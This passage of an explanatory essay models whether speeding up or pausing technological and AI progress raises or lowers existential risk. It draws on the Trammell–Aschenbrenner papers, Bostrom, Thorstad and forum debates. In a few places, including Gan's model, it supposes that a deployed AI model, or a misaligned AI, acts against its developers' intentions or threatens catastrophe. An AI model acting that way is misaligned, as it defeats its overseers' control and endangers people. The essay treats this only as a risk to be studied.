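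These figures assume that the jump avoids all the danger in today's state. If the jump instead carried the same 1/11 chance of catastrophe all at once, it would be worth 10/11 × (40 + 0.8W), or 36.4 + 0.727W. Jumping would then lose 9.1 units whatever the value of the secure future, and the chance of catastrophe would remain 27.3 percent. This is Ord's inside ending again, with nothing to replace the skipped years. If the jump carried half that danger, it would be worthwhile only if W were above 200 instead of 75.

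People who expect a secure future to be extremely valuable therefore disagree mainly about whether moving faster avoids danger or concentrates the same danger in a shorter period.

### When catastrophe is certain

If reaching a certain level of technology guaranteed extinction, getting there sooner would only shorten the time people had left. Delay would add life-years even without preventing the catastrophe. An exchange on the forum LessWrong shows how a different measure can reverse this conclusion.

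*Guys I might be an e/acc* estimates the effect of pausing AI for ten years. The title refers to effective accelerationism, a movement in favour of faster technological progress. The paper assumes that 60 million people die each year, the population is 8 billion, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) is 40 years away without a pause. In its model, the pause lowers the chance that AGI kills everyone from 10 to 5 percent, and if AGI doesn't kill everyone, it immediately ends mortality.

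Without a pause, 2.4 billion people die before AGI and an expected 800 million die because of it, a total of 3.2 billion. With a pause, the figures are 3 billion and 400 million, a total of 3.4 billion. The pause halves the risk of extinction but adds 200 million expected deaths, so the author weakly opposes it.

A commenter asked about a pause that only delayed certain extinction by ten years. Such a pause would be worse by 600 million deaths but better by 80 billion life-years, because 8 billion people would be alive for ten more years. The author first accepted that the earlier extinction would be preferable, then explained that this assumed a growing population. If the population were the same at both dates, the author thought the timing hardly mattered, apart from a mild preference for humanity continuing.

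The table compares the two measures. The life-years are calculated from the post's figures, with the population held at 8 billion until any extinction.

| | No pause | Ten-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, if the pause cuts the risk from 10% to 5% | 3.2 billion | 3.4 billion |
| Life-years over the next 50 years, same risks | 392 billion | 400 billion |
| Deaths, if extinction is certain | 10.4 billion | 11.0 billion |
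| Life-years, if extinction is certain | 320 billion | 400 billion |

When extinction is certain, the number of deaths is a poor guide to how long to delay it. Everyone who is ever born dies, and the extra 600 million deaths occur only because a steady population requires 600 million more births during the pause. Counting deaths includes each of those people as a loss but leaves out the time they live, so by that measure it would be best for the world to end immediately.

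The measures also give different results under the post's original assumptions. After year 50, an expected 7.6 billion people are alive with the pause and 7.2 billion without it, so the pause's lead in life-years keeps growing. If a year of life after AGI is twice as good as one before it, the pause starts out behind because it delays those better years, then moves ahead in about year 130.

The original conclusion also depends heavily on the inputs. Another commenter pointed out that a difference of 200 million is only about 6 percent of the total, so small errors could reverse it. In the estimate, 600 million people, or 7.5 percent of the population, would die during the ten-year wait. Even counting only deaths, the pause would be better if it cut extinction risk by more than 7.5 percentage points, for example from 10 to 2 percent.

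## Does the risk come from time spent or from steps taken?

Moving faster avoids danger if the danger comes from time spent at a given level of technology. If it comes from the steps between levels, moving faster only makes the same danger come sooner, and may add to it if rushed steps are riskier. When both kinds are present, the safest pace depends on how large each is.

### State risk and transition risk

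The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew this distinction in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A state risk lasts as long as people remain in a certain condition. An asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029 because it has another year to do so. A transition risk, also known as a step risk, comes from moving to a new condition. Eating an unfamiliar mushroom is a step risk, because the danger comes from eating it and not from the time spent deciding.

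One technology can carry risk both from the steps taken and from the time spent. Building the first nuclear weapons was a step, but the stockpiles have been dangerous every year since. For AI, Gan separates the danger of training a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows, from the danger of using a model of a given capability. The longer a model is in use, the more chances it has to act against its developers' intentions.

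The distinction influenced Bostrom's view of pace. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a set of online notes on his book, he doubted that faster progress in computer hardware was desirable, largely because he thought the state risks of a world without advanced AI were low compared with the step risk of creating it. A low state risk removes one reason to hurry, but it isn't enough to justify delay, because the step may be just as dangerous later.

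### Adding up risk by level of technology

Trammell and Aschenbrenner start with pure state risk. In their basic model, the hazard depends only on the level of technology, A, so each level is equally dangerous whenever the world reaches it. Technology keeps advancing without limit. Cumulative risk is then

X = ∫₀^∞ h(A(t)) dt

They then add up the same risk by level of technology instead of by date. Let r now stand for the speed of progress, in units of technology per year, instead of the discount rate. Passing through a small range of technology, dA, takes dA/r years, so

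X = ∫ h(A)/r(A) dA, from today's level of technology upwards

Each level contributes its hazard divided by the speed at which the world passes through it. Similarly, a driver on a road below a crumbling cliff faces a danger per minute that depends on the state of the cliff, and driving faster reduces the number of minutes spent there.

The table shows an invented path with three dangerous stages before a secure one.

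| Stage | Hazard per year | Years at normal speed | Contribution to cumulative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.1% | 50 | 0.05 |
| Dangerous | 1% | 30 | 0.30 |
| Late | 0.2% | 50 | 0.10 |
| Secure | 0 | No limit | 0 |

Cumulative risk is 0.45, which gives a 36.2 percent chance of catastrophe. Doubling the speed through the dangerous stage halves that stage's contribution to cumulative risk and lowers the chance of catastrophe to 25.9 percent. Doubling the speed through only the early stage lowers the chance to 34.6 percent.

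People living through a faster early stage might still think it had made the world less safe. At normal speed, the chance of catastrophe in the first 50 years is 4.9 percent. If the early stage lasts 25 years, the next 25 fall in the dangerous stage, and the 50-year chance rises to 24 percent. In slides for a 2025 talk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest this may create an "illusion of risky growth", because the hazard rises in the short term while the total risk falls.

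A sudden jump is the extreme case. The world passes through the skipped levels of technology at infinite speed, so they add no risk. This matches Ord's case in which the hazard curve moves earlier and the world avoids the danger of the skipped years.

A head start that later wears off can raise or lower risk. If the world gains a one-year lead in the early stage and loses it in the dangerous stage, it spends one year less at a hazard of 0.1 percent and one year more at 1 percent, which raises cumulative risk by 0.009. Conversely, pausing for a year in the early stage and catching up during the dangerous one would lower cumulative risk by 0.009, provided that catching up was not itself dangerous.

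### When the total is infinite

All these reductions depend on cumulative risk being finite. If it is infinite, a temporary acceleration removes only a finite amount of risk, so the chance of surviving forever remains zero. A permanent acceleration can sometimes raise that chance above zero.

For example, suppose the hazard is 1 percent a year divided by the level of technology, which starts at 1. If technology gains 0.01 every year, the hazard falls to half its starting level after one century and a third after two, and cumulative risk grows without limit, as on the earlier path. If technology instead grows by 1 percent a year, it initially advances at the same speed, but its level reaches 2.7 after a century and cumulative risk levels off at 1. The chance of never suffering the catastrophe is then 37 percent instead of zero.

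Permanently doubling the original speed would not have achieved this, because half of an infinite total is still infinite. In this example, progress has to keep getting faster.

The speed of progress can change how soon a catastrophe happens, even when it can't change whether one eventually does. Suppose the hazard is 0.1 percent a year today and will rise permanently to 1 percent once technology reaches a certain level, which will take 50 years at the current pace. Catastrophe is eventually certain, and the average time until it happens is about 144 years. If progress runs at double speed, the world reaches the more dangerous level after 25 years and the average falls to about 122 years. If progress stops today, the average is 1,000 years.

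Trammell and Aschenbrenner find the same possibility in a version of their model where the hazard settles permanently above zero. Someone who cared only about the chance of surviving for ever would be indifferent between these paths, but someone who valued each additional year of civilisation would prefer the halt, unless life at the higher level of technology was much better.

### When the hazard depends on speed

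Pure state risk makes the effect of faster progress look simpler than it is, because the act of developing a technology adds no danger. To include transition risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard also depend on the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ (the Greek letter zeta):

hazard = k × A^α × r^ζ

Here k sets the overall level of danger, and α determines whether introducing later technologies is more or less dangerous than introducing earlier ones. If ζ is zero, the hazard doesn't depend on speed, and the model returns to pure state risk. If ζ is above zero, the hazard disappears whenever progress stops.

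Dividing by the speed again gives the risk of passing each level:

X = ∫ k × A^α × r^(ζ − 1) dA

Speed now appears only with the exponent ζ − 1, so its effect depends on whether ζ is above or below 1. Doubling the speed halves the time the world spends at each level. If ζ is below 1, the yearly hazard less than doubles, so total risk falls. If ζ is exactly 1, the hazard doubles and total risk stays the same. If ζ is above 1, the hazard more than doubles and total risk rises.

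Trammell and Aschenbrenner interpret technological progress as a series of risky experiments. The value of ζ then describes whether running several experiments at once is more dangerous than running them one after another. It could be above 1 if running them at once left no time to learn from one before starting the next.

The neutral case matches the "Russian roulette" model that the economist Charles Jones published in 2016, in which each technological advance carries its own chance of disaster. Pulling the trigger more often raises the risk per hour, but the chance of surviving five pulls is the same however long the player waits between them. Jones's later model of AI risk has the same property.

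Bostrom has compared invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a destructive one. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of an early draft by Aschenbrenner, observes that drawing faster only brings the same risk forward. The commenter also compares this to crossing a fixed distance in the rain. Running reduces the time spent under falling drops, but if the drops hung motionless, a runner would hit as many as a walker.

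The example chain shows all three effects. Doubling its two progress rates, 0.10 and 0.04 a year, multiplies the hazard of 0.01 by 2^ζ, and halving them divides it by the same factor.

| ζ | Hazard at double speed | Chance of catastrophe at half speed | At original speed | At double speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 44.4% | 27.3% | 15.3% |
| 1 | 0.02 | 27.3% | 27.3% | 27.3% |
| 2 | 0.04 | 15.3% | 27.3% | 44.4% |

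When ζ is 1, progress and danger speed up in proportion, so the change of pace is uniform and the odds of catastrophe stay the same. The other rows differ greatly from this one. At double speed, catastrophe is nearly three times as likely with a ζ of 2 as with a ζ of 0.

A faster path can lower the chance of catastrophe and still be worse, because the world passes through its good years more quickly. When ζ is 0, doubling the progress rates raises the chance of reaching the secure future from 72.7 to 84.7 percent but lowers the value accrued beforehand from 45.5 to 25.9. The faster path then has a higher expected value only if the secure future, W, is worth more than about 164. When ζ is 2, doubling the rates lowers both the chance of reaching the secure future and the value accrued beforehand.

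### How the mix changes the result

Gan's model of AI development combines a hazard that depends only on capability with a hazard proportional to the speed of capability gains. Slowing down increases the total hazard of the first kind, because the world spends longer at each level of capability, but doesn't change the total of the second.

In Gan's scenario of unrestrained development, half of the cumulative hazard of 1.386 is state risk. If development took twice as long at every level of capability, with protection at each level unchanged, state risk would double and the chance of catastrophe would rise from 75 to 87.5 percent. If development took half as long, the chance would fall to 64.6 percent. But Gan chose the equal split for the scenario rather than estimating it, and in the full model, safety research can also build more protection during a slower period.

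In this scenario, the risk of catastrophe during a pause depends heavily on when the pause happens. State risk is 0.00235 a month at the start and about 0.60 a month just before the final level of capability. A one-month pause would carry about a 0.2 percent chance of catastrophe at the start and a 45 percent chance at the later stage, unless safety work reduced the later hazard during the month. If most of the danger comes from powerful systems already in use, pausing before developers build them is therefore much safer than pausing afterwards.

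### Finding the safest speed

A simple formula can combine a constant state risk with two kinds of transition risk. Let r be the speed relative to the normal pace, so that r = 1 means normal speed, and let the yearly hazard be

h = a + b·r + c·r²

The first part, a, is the danger that continues even if progress stops. The second, b·r, is proportional to speed, as in Russian roulette. The third, c·r², is the extra danger from rushing. The three parts correspond to ζ = 0, 1 and 2.

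Now consider the progress that the world makes in one year at normal speed. At speed r, it takes 1/r years, so the risk of making that progress is

h/r = a/r + b + c·r

Going faster reduces the first term, leaves the second unchanged and increases the third. Differentiating with respect to r and setting the result to zero gives the safest speed:

−a/r² + c = 0, so r = √(a/c)

At this speed, a/r equals c·r, so state risk and the danger of rushing contribute equally. The constant b increases the total risk but doesn't affect the best speed.

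The table uses invented values of 0.1 percent for a and 0.4 percent for c. It leaves out b, which would add the same amount to every row.

| Speed, r | Years to make one normal year's progress | State risk, a/r | Risk from rushing, c·r | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.00% | 0.04% | 1.04% |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.50% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.20% | 0.20% | 0.40% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.10% | 0.40% | 0.50% |
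| 2 | 0.5 | 0.05% | 0.80% | 0.85% |

With these numbers, half speed is safest. The risk at a quarter of normal speed is the same as at normal speed, and at a tenth it is twice as high. So even if slowing progress somewhat would reduce the risk, slowing it much more could increase it.

The safest speed is sensitive to the ratio of a to c. If rushing were far less dangerous, with c at 0.001 percent, the safest speed would be ten times normal, and if c were 10 percent, it would be a tenth of normal. Because the speed depends on the square root of the ratio, a hundredfold error in the ratio produces only a tenfold error in the speed.

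Trammell and Aschenbrenner gave their argument a similar form when they revised their paper in December 2025. In the 2024 version, they emphasised that speeding up all technology equally tends to reduce cumulative risk, and treated direct danger from acceleration as an exception. In the revised abstract, they instead describe a growth rate that minimises risk, which they conclude is typically positive and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth both raises consumption and lowers cumulative risk.

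The revision also challenges models that treat a halt as perfectly safe. In 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, Web Smith quotes the authors' explanation that if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, faster growth increases transition risk. The safest rate may then be finite, but it is still above zero if there is any state risk. Likewise, the safest speed in the formula is finite if c is above zero and positive if a is above zero.

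The quoted passage doesn't establish Smith's stronger conclusion that slowing technological progress usually raises the total probability of civilisational failure if danger already exists. State risk makes a speed of zero too slow, but the current speed could still be too fast, as it is in the table.

### Counting the value of the years

The safest speed isn't necessarily the best one, because hurrying also shortens the time people spend enjoying life at each stage. Over a short stretch of progress, people gain u/r in value while the world faces a risk of h/r of losing V, the value of the future. If the stretch is short enough for its speed not to affect V, the net cost is

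V·(a/r + b + c·r) − u/r = (a·V − u)/r + b·V + c·V·r

When a·V is greater than u, the best speed is

r = √((a·V − u)/(c·V))

The table gives results for the same a and c, with the flow value u set to 1, so V is measured in years of life at today's level.

| Value of the future, V | Best speed relative to normal |
|---|---|
| So large that only risk matters | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.47 |
| 2,000 | 0.35 |
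| 1,100 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 or less | Slower is always better |

At V = 10,000, the value of the extra years hardly affects the best speed. At V = 2,000, it lowers the best speed by almost a third. When V is 1,000 or less, state risk alone no longer justifies any progress.

This threshold, u/a, comes from the earlier condition for skipping ahead, h·V > u, with the full hazard h replaced by the state risk a. Moving faster can shorten how long people face state risk, but it can't avoid the danger of the steps themselves, so using all of today's hazard would exaggerate the benefit of speed.

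### Why a halt differs from going slowly

A slower world still takes every step eventually, while a permanent halt prevents the later ones. In Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers and a fresh spin before each pull, the chance of surviving five pulls is 40 percent, however much time passes between them. Stopping after two pulls raises the chance of survival to 69 percent.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore find that if all risk comes from taking steps, a complete halt is the safest path, even when a faster pace would be safer than a slower one. In Jones's roulette model, stopping at some finite level of technology can be best, but how quickly society reaches that level doesn't affect the risk.

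State risk reverses the long-run comparison because a permanent halt leaves that risk in place forever. A temporary pause adds state risk only while it lasts, but the world still takes the same steps afterward. The pause therefore lowers the overall chance of catastrophe only if something improves in the meantime.

A permanent halt may still be safer for a very long time. In another forum discussion, *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a participant considers a world that faces little danger now but must pass through higher risk, a "risk mountain", to reach safety. If that risk is high enough, halting could be preferable.

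In Gan's unrestrained scenario, crossing the mountain carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If the current hazard is 0.1 percent a year, a halted world would take 1,386 years to accumulate the same risk, so anyone concerned only with the next few centuries should prefer the halt. Over an unlimited future, the halted world has no chance of survival, while the world that crosses has a 25 percent chance if the danger ends after the crossing.

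The choice between halting and crossing can depend on the value of the secure future. Without discounting, halting is worth an expected 1,000 more years at today's level before catastrophe. Ignoring the short crossing period, a 25 percent chance of the secure future is worth more than that only if the secure future is worth over 4,000 such years.

### Would the danger fade if invention stopped?

The case against a permanent halt assumes that today's hazard would persist. The commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* who suggested the rain comparison questioned this. If growth stopped for 1,000 years, the commenter expected the hazard to fall close to zero, because nobody would be inventing dangerous technologies. The commenter also thought that a sudden leap to the end of technological growth would probably be quite dangerous, although in the model such a leap avoids almost all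 of the danger.

Others in the discussion pointed out that some danger would remain from nuclear weapons, climate change and biotechnology. The commenter then started from Ord's estimate of a roughly 19 percent chance of existential catastrophe from human causes over the next century. After removing unaligned AI and unforeseen risks and lowering the risk from engineered pandemics, the commenter estimated a 0.3 to 4 percent chance for a century without growth.

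A later reply objected that Ord's estimate doesn't measure the current hazard, because it mostly reflects technologies that don't exist yet. The reply supposed that the current hazard was 1 percent a century and guessed that about 80 percent of it came from existing conditions such as nuclear stockpiles. Under these assumptions, halting growth would lower the hazard only from 1 to 0.8 percent a century.

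The two sides were partly measuring different things. The commenter compared a century without technological progress to one in which technology continues to advance, while the reply compared the hazard just before a halt to the hazard just after it. A halt could therefore avoid most of the risk expected this century even if it barely reduced the hazard when it began.

The risk that remains during a halt matters more the longer the halt lasts. The chance of surviving a 1,000-year halt would be 97 percent if that risk were 0.3 percent a century, 92 percent if it were 0.8 percent, and 66 percent if it were 4 percent. If growth then resumed with nothing else changed, the world would still face the dangers it had postponed.

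If the reply's guess is right that state risk is 0.8 percent a century, and the other 0.2 percent comes entirely from rushing, the safest speed is √(0.8/0.2), or twice the current one. If some of that 0.2 percent is the fixed risk of each step, the safest speed is higher still. If rushing instead accounted for 0.8 percent and state risk for 0.2 percent, the safest speed would be half the current one. Even an accurate split for today wouldn't be enough to determine the best pace for later stages of AI development, when the danger from steps might be much larger.

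Another participant suggested that people who expect the danger to fade may be imagining that safety work continues after other progress stops. This work could include developing clean energy or improving relations between the United States and China. The hazard would then depend on more than the level of technology, and a permanent halt would not make catastrophe inevitable. If a hazard of 0.8 percent a century halved every century, the chance of ever suffering a human-made catastrophe would be about 1.1 percent.

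## Does safety keep pace when technology speeds up?

Moving faster through a dangerous level of technology lowers state risk only if whatever makes that level safe also arrives sooner. Its timing may not depend on how fast the economy grows, or faster growth may bring it sooner by making people rich enough to insist on safety.

### A safety factor that follows the calendar

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample to their own result that faster progress lowers state risk. The hazard is the level of technology, A, multiplied by a safety factor, x, which falls with the calendar:

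h(t) = A(t) × x(t), where x(t) = (1 + t)^(−2)

A lower x means a safer world. It stands for policies and tools that improve with time, however fast technology advances. If technology grows as A(t) = (1 + t)^k, the hazard is (1 + t)^(k − 2), and the cumulative risk up to date T is

X(T) = ∫₀ᵀ (1 + t)^(k − 2) dt = [1 − (1 + T)^(k − 1)] / (1 − k)

When k is below 1, the power of (1 + T) shrinks towards zero and the total levels off at 1/(1 − k). When k is above 1, the power grows without limit, and so does the total. The total also grows without limit when k is exactly 1, because the integral is then the natural logarithm of 1 + T. Raising k from below 1 to 1 or more therefore reduces the chance of surviving forever to zero. For k from 1 up to 2, the hazard still falls towards zero, but too slowly to keep the total finite.

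The table applies this to a world where the hazard starts at 0.1 percent a year and t is in centuries.

| Growth exponent, k | Survival to 100 years | To 1,000 years | To 10,000 years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (technology stands still) | 95% | 91% | 91% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 87% | 84% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 94% | 81% | 69% | 37% |
| 1 | 93% | 79% | 63% | 0 |
| 1.5 | 92% | 63% | 16% | 0 |

The paths are hard to tell apart during the first century. Halting technology is the safest of them. A permanent halt made catastrophe inevitable when the hazard depended only on technology, but here safety keeps improving during the halt.

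Technology takes 9,900 years to reach ten times its present level when k is 0.5, and about 364 years when k is 1.5. The faster world reaches that level with much less protection, so its yearly hazard there is about 460 times as high. It also moves through the level about 65 times as fast. The risk from passing the level is the yearly hazard divided by the speed, so it is still about seven times as high in the faster world.

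If safety sped up as well, faster progress would again reduce risk. With k at 0.5, doubling the pace of both technology and safety cuts cumulative risk from 0.2 to 0.1 and raises the chance of survival from 82 to 90 percent.

### A planner who buys safety

In the abstract of their December 2025 revision, Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that progress can reduce risk indirectly by bringing technical solutions sooner and by making society willing to pay more for safety. Their 2024 paper develops the second idea by supposing that an imagined planner, who decides for the whole society, chooses x.

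Society could consume A, but the planner allows it to consume only a share, x, between 0 and 1:

C = A × x

Society gives up the rest for safety. This can mean spending on pandemic detection, or forgoing the benefits of a production process that the planner bans. The hazard is

h = m × A^α × x^β

where m sets the overall level of danger. Since α is above zero, new technology makes the world more dangerous if the planner does nothing. The exponent β measures how strongly the hazard responds to sacrifices of consumption. It is above 1, so the first sacrifices reduce the hazard most.

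The model also requires β to be greater than α. Replacing x with C/A shows why:

h = m × A^(α − β) × C^β

As technology advances, society can lower the hazard while keeping consumption the same by putting all its gains into safety. If β were no greater than α, the hazard could fall to zero only if consumption did too, and zero consumption would itself destroy civilisation.

The last parameter, γ (gamma), is the curvature of the utility function. It measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. At consumption level C, an extra unit is worth C^(−γ). Doubling consumption halves that value if γ is 1 and cuts it by about 65 percent if γ is 1.5.

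### The existential risk Kuznets curve

While society is poor, extra consumption is worth a lot and the future is worth less than it will be later, so the planner makes no sacrifices for safety and the hazard rises with technology. Once society is rich enough, the planner starts restricting consumption for safety, and the hazard falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this pattern an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the environmental Kuznets curve, a hypothesis that pollution rises and then falls as countries grow richer.

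How fast the hazard falls depends on γ. After restrictions begin, the planner balances the benefit of slightly higher consumption against the danger it brings:

C × C^(−γ) = β × h × V

The left side is the value of a small percentage increase in consumption. The right side is the expected loss from the resulting increase in the hazard, with V as the value of the future. Rearranging gives

h = C^(1 − γ) / (β × V)

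If γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling, so V levels off. Consumption keeps growing exponentially, which makes C^(1 − γ) shrink exponentially. The hazard shrinks with it, so cumulative risk is finite and the world has a chance of surviving forever.

If γ is below 1, V eventually grows as fast as C^(1 − γ), so the two cancel and the hazard stays constant above zero, making catastrophe certain. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t, which is still too slow to prevent eventual catastrophe. Long-run survival therefore requires γ above 1, meaning that people lose interest in further consumption quickly enough to spend heavily on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner take 1.5 as a central estimate of γ from macroeconomic research.

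Faster technological growth now favors survival, whereas it worked against survival in the calendar example. Suppose that technology grows in proportion to t^k, with γ at 1.5, α at 1 and β at 2. The paper's condition for survival then requires k to be above 5, compared with below 1 when safety followed the calendar.

### What the simulation shows

Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate the planner's choices with those values, technology growth of 2 percent a year and a discount rate of 2 percent. The simulation starts in about 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and the present is year 75. The simulated chance of surviving forever, starting from today, is about 65 percent.

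The simulation's parameters are set so that today's hazard is about 0.1 percent a year and begins to fall around year 100, so the date of the peak is an assumption, not a forecast. The hazard peaks at roughly 0.16 percent a year. In the long run, it falls by only 0.4 percent of its level each year, so it takes about 170 years to halve. Consumption grows by 0.8 percent a year while technology grows by 2 percent, because society gives up a growing share of what it could consume.

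A 65 percent chance of survival corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 0.43. Only about 0.03 of this comes before the hazard peaks, so even with ideal policy, more than nine-tenths of the remaining danger comes during the long decline after the peak.

The simulation also shows what a ten-year leap in technology would achieve today. The world would skip the danger of the next ten years, a cumulative risk of

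0.05 × (e^0.2 − 1) = 0.011

This multiplies the chance of survival by 1.011, raising it by about 0.7 percentage points. Once restrictions have begun, a gradual acceleration can also justify restricting risky activity more strictly now, because a planner who expects a richer future has more to lose.

Safety spending can also make acceleration less dangerous when the risk comes from taking steps. Without a planner, acceleration raises total risk when ζ, the exponent on speed, is above 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that when a planner is already restricting consumption, a brief acceleration raises total risk only if ζ is above 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 for the simulation's values of β and γ.

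They warn that this result relies on one safety measure covering many experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases can protect against ten laboratories just as well as against one, but each laboratory still needs its own safety equipment. Running experiments at the same time doesn't lower the cost of measures that each laboratory needs separately.

### Will the dangerous period end?

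In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad challenges the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level if humanity survives. People who think risk is high usually blame powerful new technologies. Thorstad argues that the same reasoning suggests risk will rise, because future technologies will be more powerful.

He shows how much the value of reducing risk depends on the length of the dangerous period. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20 percent a century until the danger ends and 0.1 percent a century afterward. The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 percent.

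| Length of the dangerous period | Chance of surviving it | Value of the reduction, in centuries of present life |
|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 64% | 16 |
| 10 centuries | 11% | 2.8 |
| 50 centuries | 0.001% | 0.1 |

Getting past some of today's danger, whether through acceleration or safety work, is worth little if almost as much danger lies ahead for thousands of years. In the planner's simulation, risk peaks at the equivalent of about 15 percent a century and then declines slowly, so the Kuznets curve doesn't produce the quick drop that Thorstad thinks the hypothesis needs.

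Thorstad considers other reasons to expect a safer future and finds them weak. One is that humanity will become wiser, perhaps by acting as a single community. But some countries already contain at least 5 percent of the world's population, so unity could multiply the number of people such a country considers by at most 20, far less than the fall in risk requires. Another is space settlement, which would protect against asteroids, but a misaligned AI or an engineered virus that could kill everyone on Earth could probably reach a colony on Mars.

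Thorstad regards the Kuznets curve as one of the best arguments for the hypothesis but has several objections to it. He addresses a 2020 version by Aschenbrenner, in which the hazard rises with the production of consumption goods, and objects that people worried about AI and bioterrorism mostly blame technology itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their newer model withstands his criticism. In it, technology does raise the hazard directly, but they still assume that enough restriction can make any technology almost perfectly safe. If even a small part of the hazard were permanent, long-run survival would again be impossible.

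Another objection is that safety technologies may themselves be dangerous. A system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also direct them towards it, and Thorstad notes that some leading researchers on existential risk oppose developing one for this reason.

He leaves aside the possibility that AI itself will end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under the control of one entity that can manage the risks. The example chain includes an exit from danger of this kind, at an assumed rate of 0.04 a year. If the rate were 0.004, the chance of catastrophe would rise from 27 to 74 percent. A case for hurrying towards advanced AI therefore needs a reason to expect the danger to end fairly soon after it arrives.

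### How far real policy is from the planner's

Governments may not spend on safety as the planner does. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that governments should spend much more, and that standard cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify more prevention without appealing to the value of the distant future. In the forum version, they add that a policy following that analysis would reduce existential risk almost as much as one that gave overwhelming weight to future generations.

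By one estimate, spending 400 billion dollars well over ten years would reduce the chance of existential catastrophe in that decade from 1.85 percent to 1.75 percent or less. Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate that this would sacrifice about 0.06 percent of world consumption for a relative cut in risk of at least 5.4 percent. For their model to produce that large a cut from that sacrifice, β would have to be above 86, compared with 2 in the simulation.

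The value of β makes a large difference to what a planner would do today. In the simulation, a year of life is worth four times a year's consumption. With a 2 percent discount rate and a hazard of 0.1 percent, the future is worth about 190 years of present consumption, ignoring growth. Suppose the planner could reduce the risk by giving up 0.1 percent of consumption for a year. If β is 2, the reduction is worth about 0.04 percent of a year's consumption, less than it costs. If β is 86.7, it is worth about 1.6 percent, or 16 times the cost, and a rational planner would already be spending heavily.

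Ord estimated that, as of 2020, the world spent roughly 100 million dollars a year specifically on reducing existential risk, or about 0.0001 percent of consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this probably greatly underestimates the relevant effort, partly because it leaves out consumption lost to regulation. Even if the true figure were 100 times higher, it would still be well below the 0.06 percent that Shulman and Thornley consider clearly worthwhile. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, revised April 2026) similarly finds current spending on AI safety and alignment too low for the scale and urgency of the risk.

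Underspending on safety does not by itself reverse the case for growth. If governments always gave safety a tenth of its proper weight, the long-run hazard in the simulated model would be about six times as high at each level of technology, but it would still fall at the same rate as society grew richer. Survival would be less likely, though still possible. The case for growth fails if greater wealth doesn't lead to more safety at all, because safety then follows a timetable that doesn't depend on wealth, as in the calendar example.

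Carl Shulman's criticism of Aschenbrenner's early draft, reproduced by a commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, suggests why this might happen. He argues that modeling decisions as those of a single planner for the whole world assumes away "approximately all of the problem". Such a planner would build no nuclear weapons, yet countries built thousands. Each country suffers only part of the damage from a global catastrophe, while falling behind a rival may mean conquest. Fear of a rival can therefore lead a country to develop dangerous technology no matter how rich it becomes.

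Recent models of AI races partly support this criticism. In the draft paper *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, Currie (2026) finds that if racing increases consumption, competitors eventually stop racing once they are rich enough. This is the same wealth effect that applies to a planner, but the outcome is still often worse than the one a planner would choose. A team with a large lead can sometimes adopt the best level of safety and still win, but closely matched teams are less able to do so.

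Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that giving each firm more resources always brings forward the expected arrival of artificial general intelligence, but can raise or lower the conditional risk of doom, with the direction changing at a cutoff. Consolidating firms, regulating their resources, helping them make binding commitments and creating a cautious public competitor can each improve the outcome in some circumstances.

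Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that poor policy could reduce or reverse the benefit of acceleration, but think the failure would have to be severe and lasting. They also stress that their results are not a reason to oppose regulating risky technologies, because in their model growth lowers risk mainly by bringing strict regulation sooner. If rivalry prevents that regulation, as Shulman fears, the planner's model offers little support for speeding up AI.

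### Advancing protective technologies first

When safety and technology move at different speeds, differential technological development, an approach associated with Bostrom, tries to change the order in which technologies arrive instead of the overall pace, by advancing protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's results do not rule out this approach, because they cover only faster movement along the path that technology would have taken anyway. Inventing a risky technology sooner without bringing forward its safeguards changes that path, so the results do not cover it.

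The calendar example shows how effective this could be. Let the safety factor fall as (1 + t)^(−s) instead of (1 + t)^(−2). Cumulative risk is then finite only if

s > k + 1

If technology's exponent, k, is 1.5 and safety's exponent, s, is 2, survival is impossible. It becomes possible if k falls below 1 or s rises above 2.5. Either slowing technology to a k of 0.5 or speeding up safety to an s of 3 gives an 82 percent chance of surviving forever, but only speeding up safety keeps the faster growth.

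A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* describes a similar idea as "pulling the curve sideways", in which society would devote a larger share of its resources to safety without reducing growth. The commenter thinks this is mostly what people concerned about existential risk are already trying to do.

Direct safety work may also be much cheaper than general acceleration. Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion would reduce risk by at least 0.1 points over a decade, while the simulated leap would have to increase the world's productive capacity by 22 percent to gain 0.7 points. This comparison is rough because the figures come from different models. Aschenbrenner, in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, notes that some safety spending may improve safety only temporarily, whereas even a year of slightly faster growth would leave people permanently richer and so more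 willing to pay for safety. Safety research could also bring lasting improvements.

It can be hard to identify which technologies are protective. Asteroid deflection, for example, could help or harm. AI research has the same problem, since a method that makes a system follow instructions more reliably could also make it more useful to someone with dangerous aims.

### Does AI speed up safety research too?

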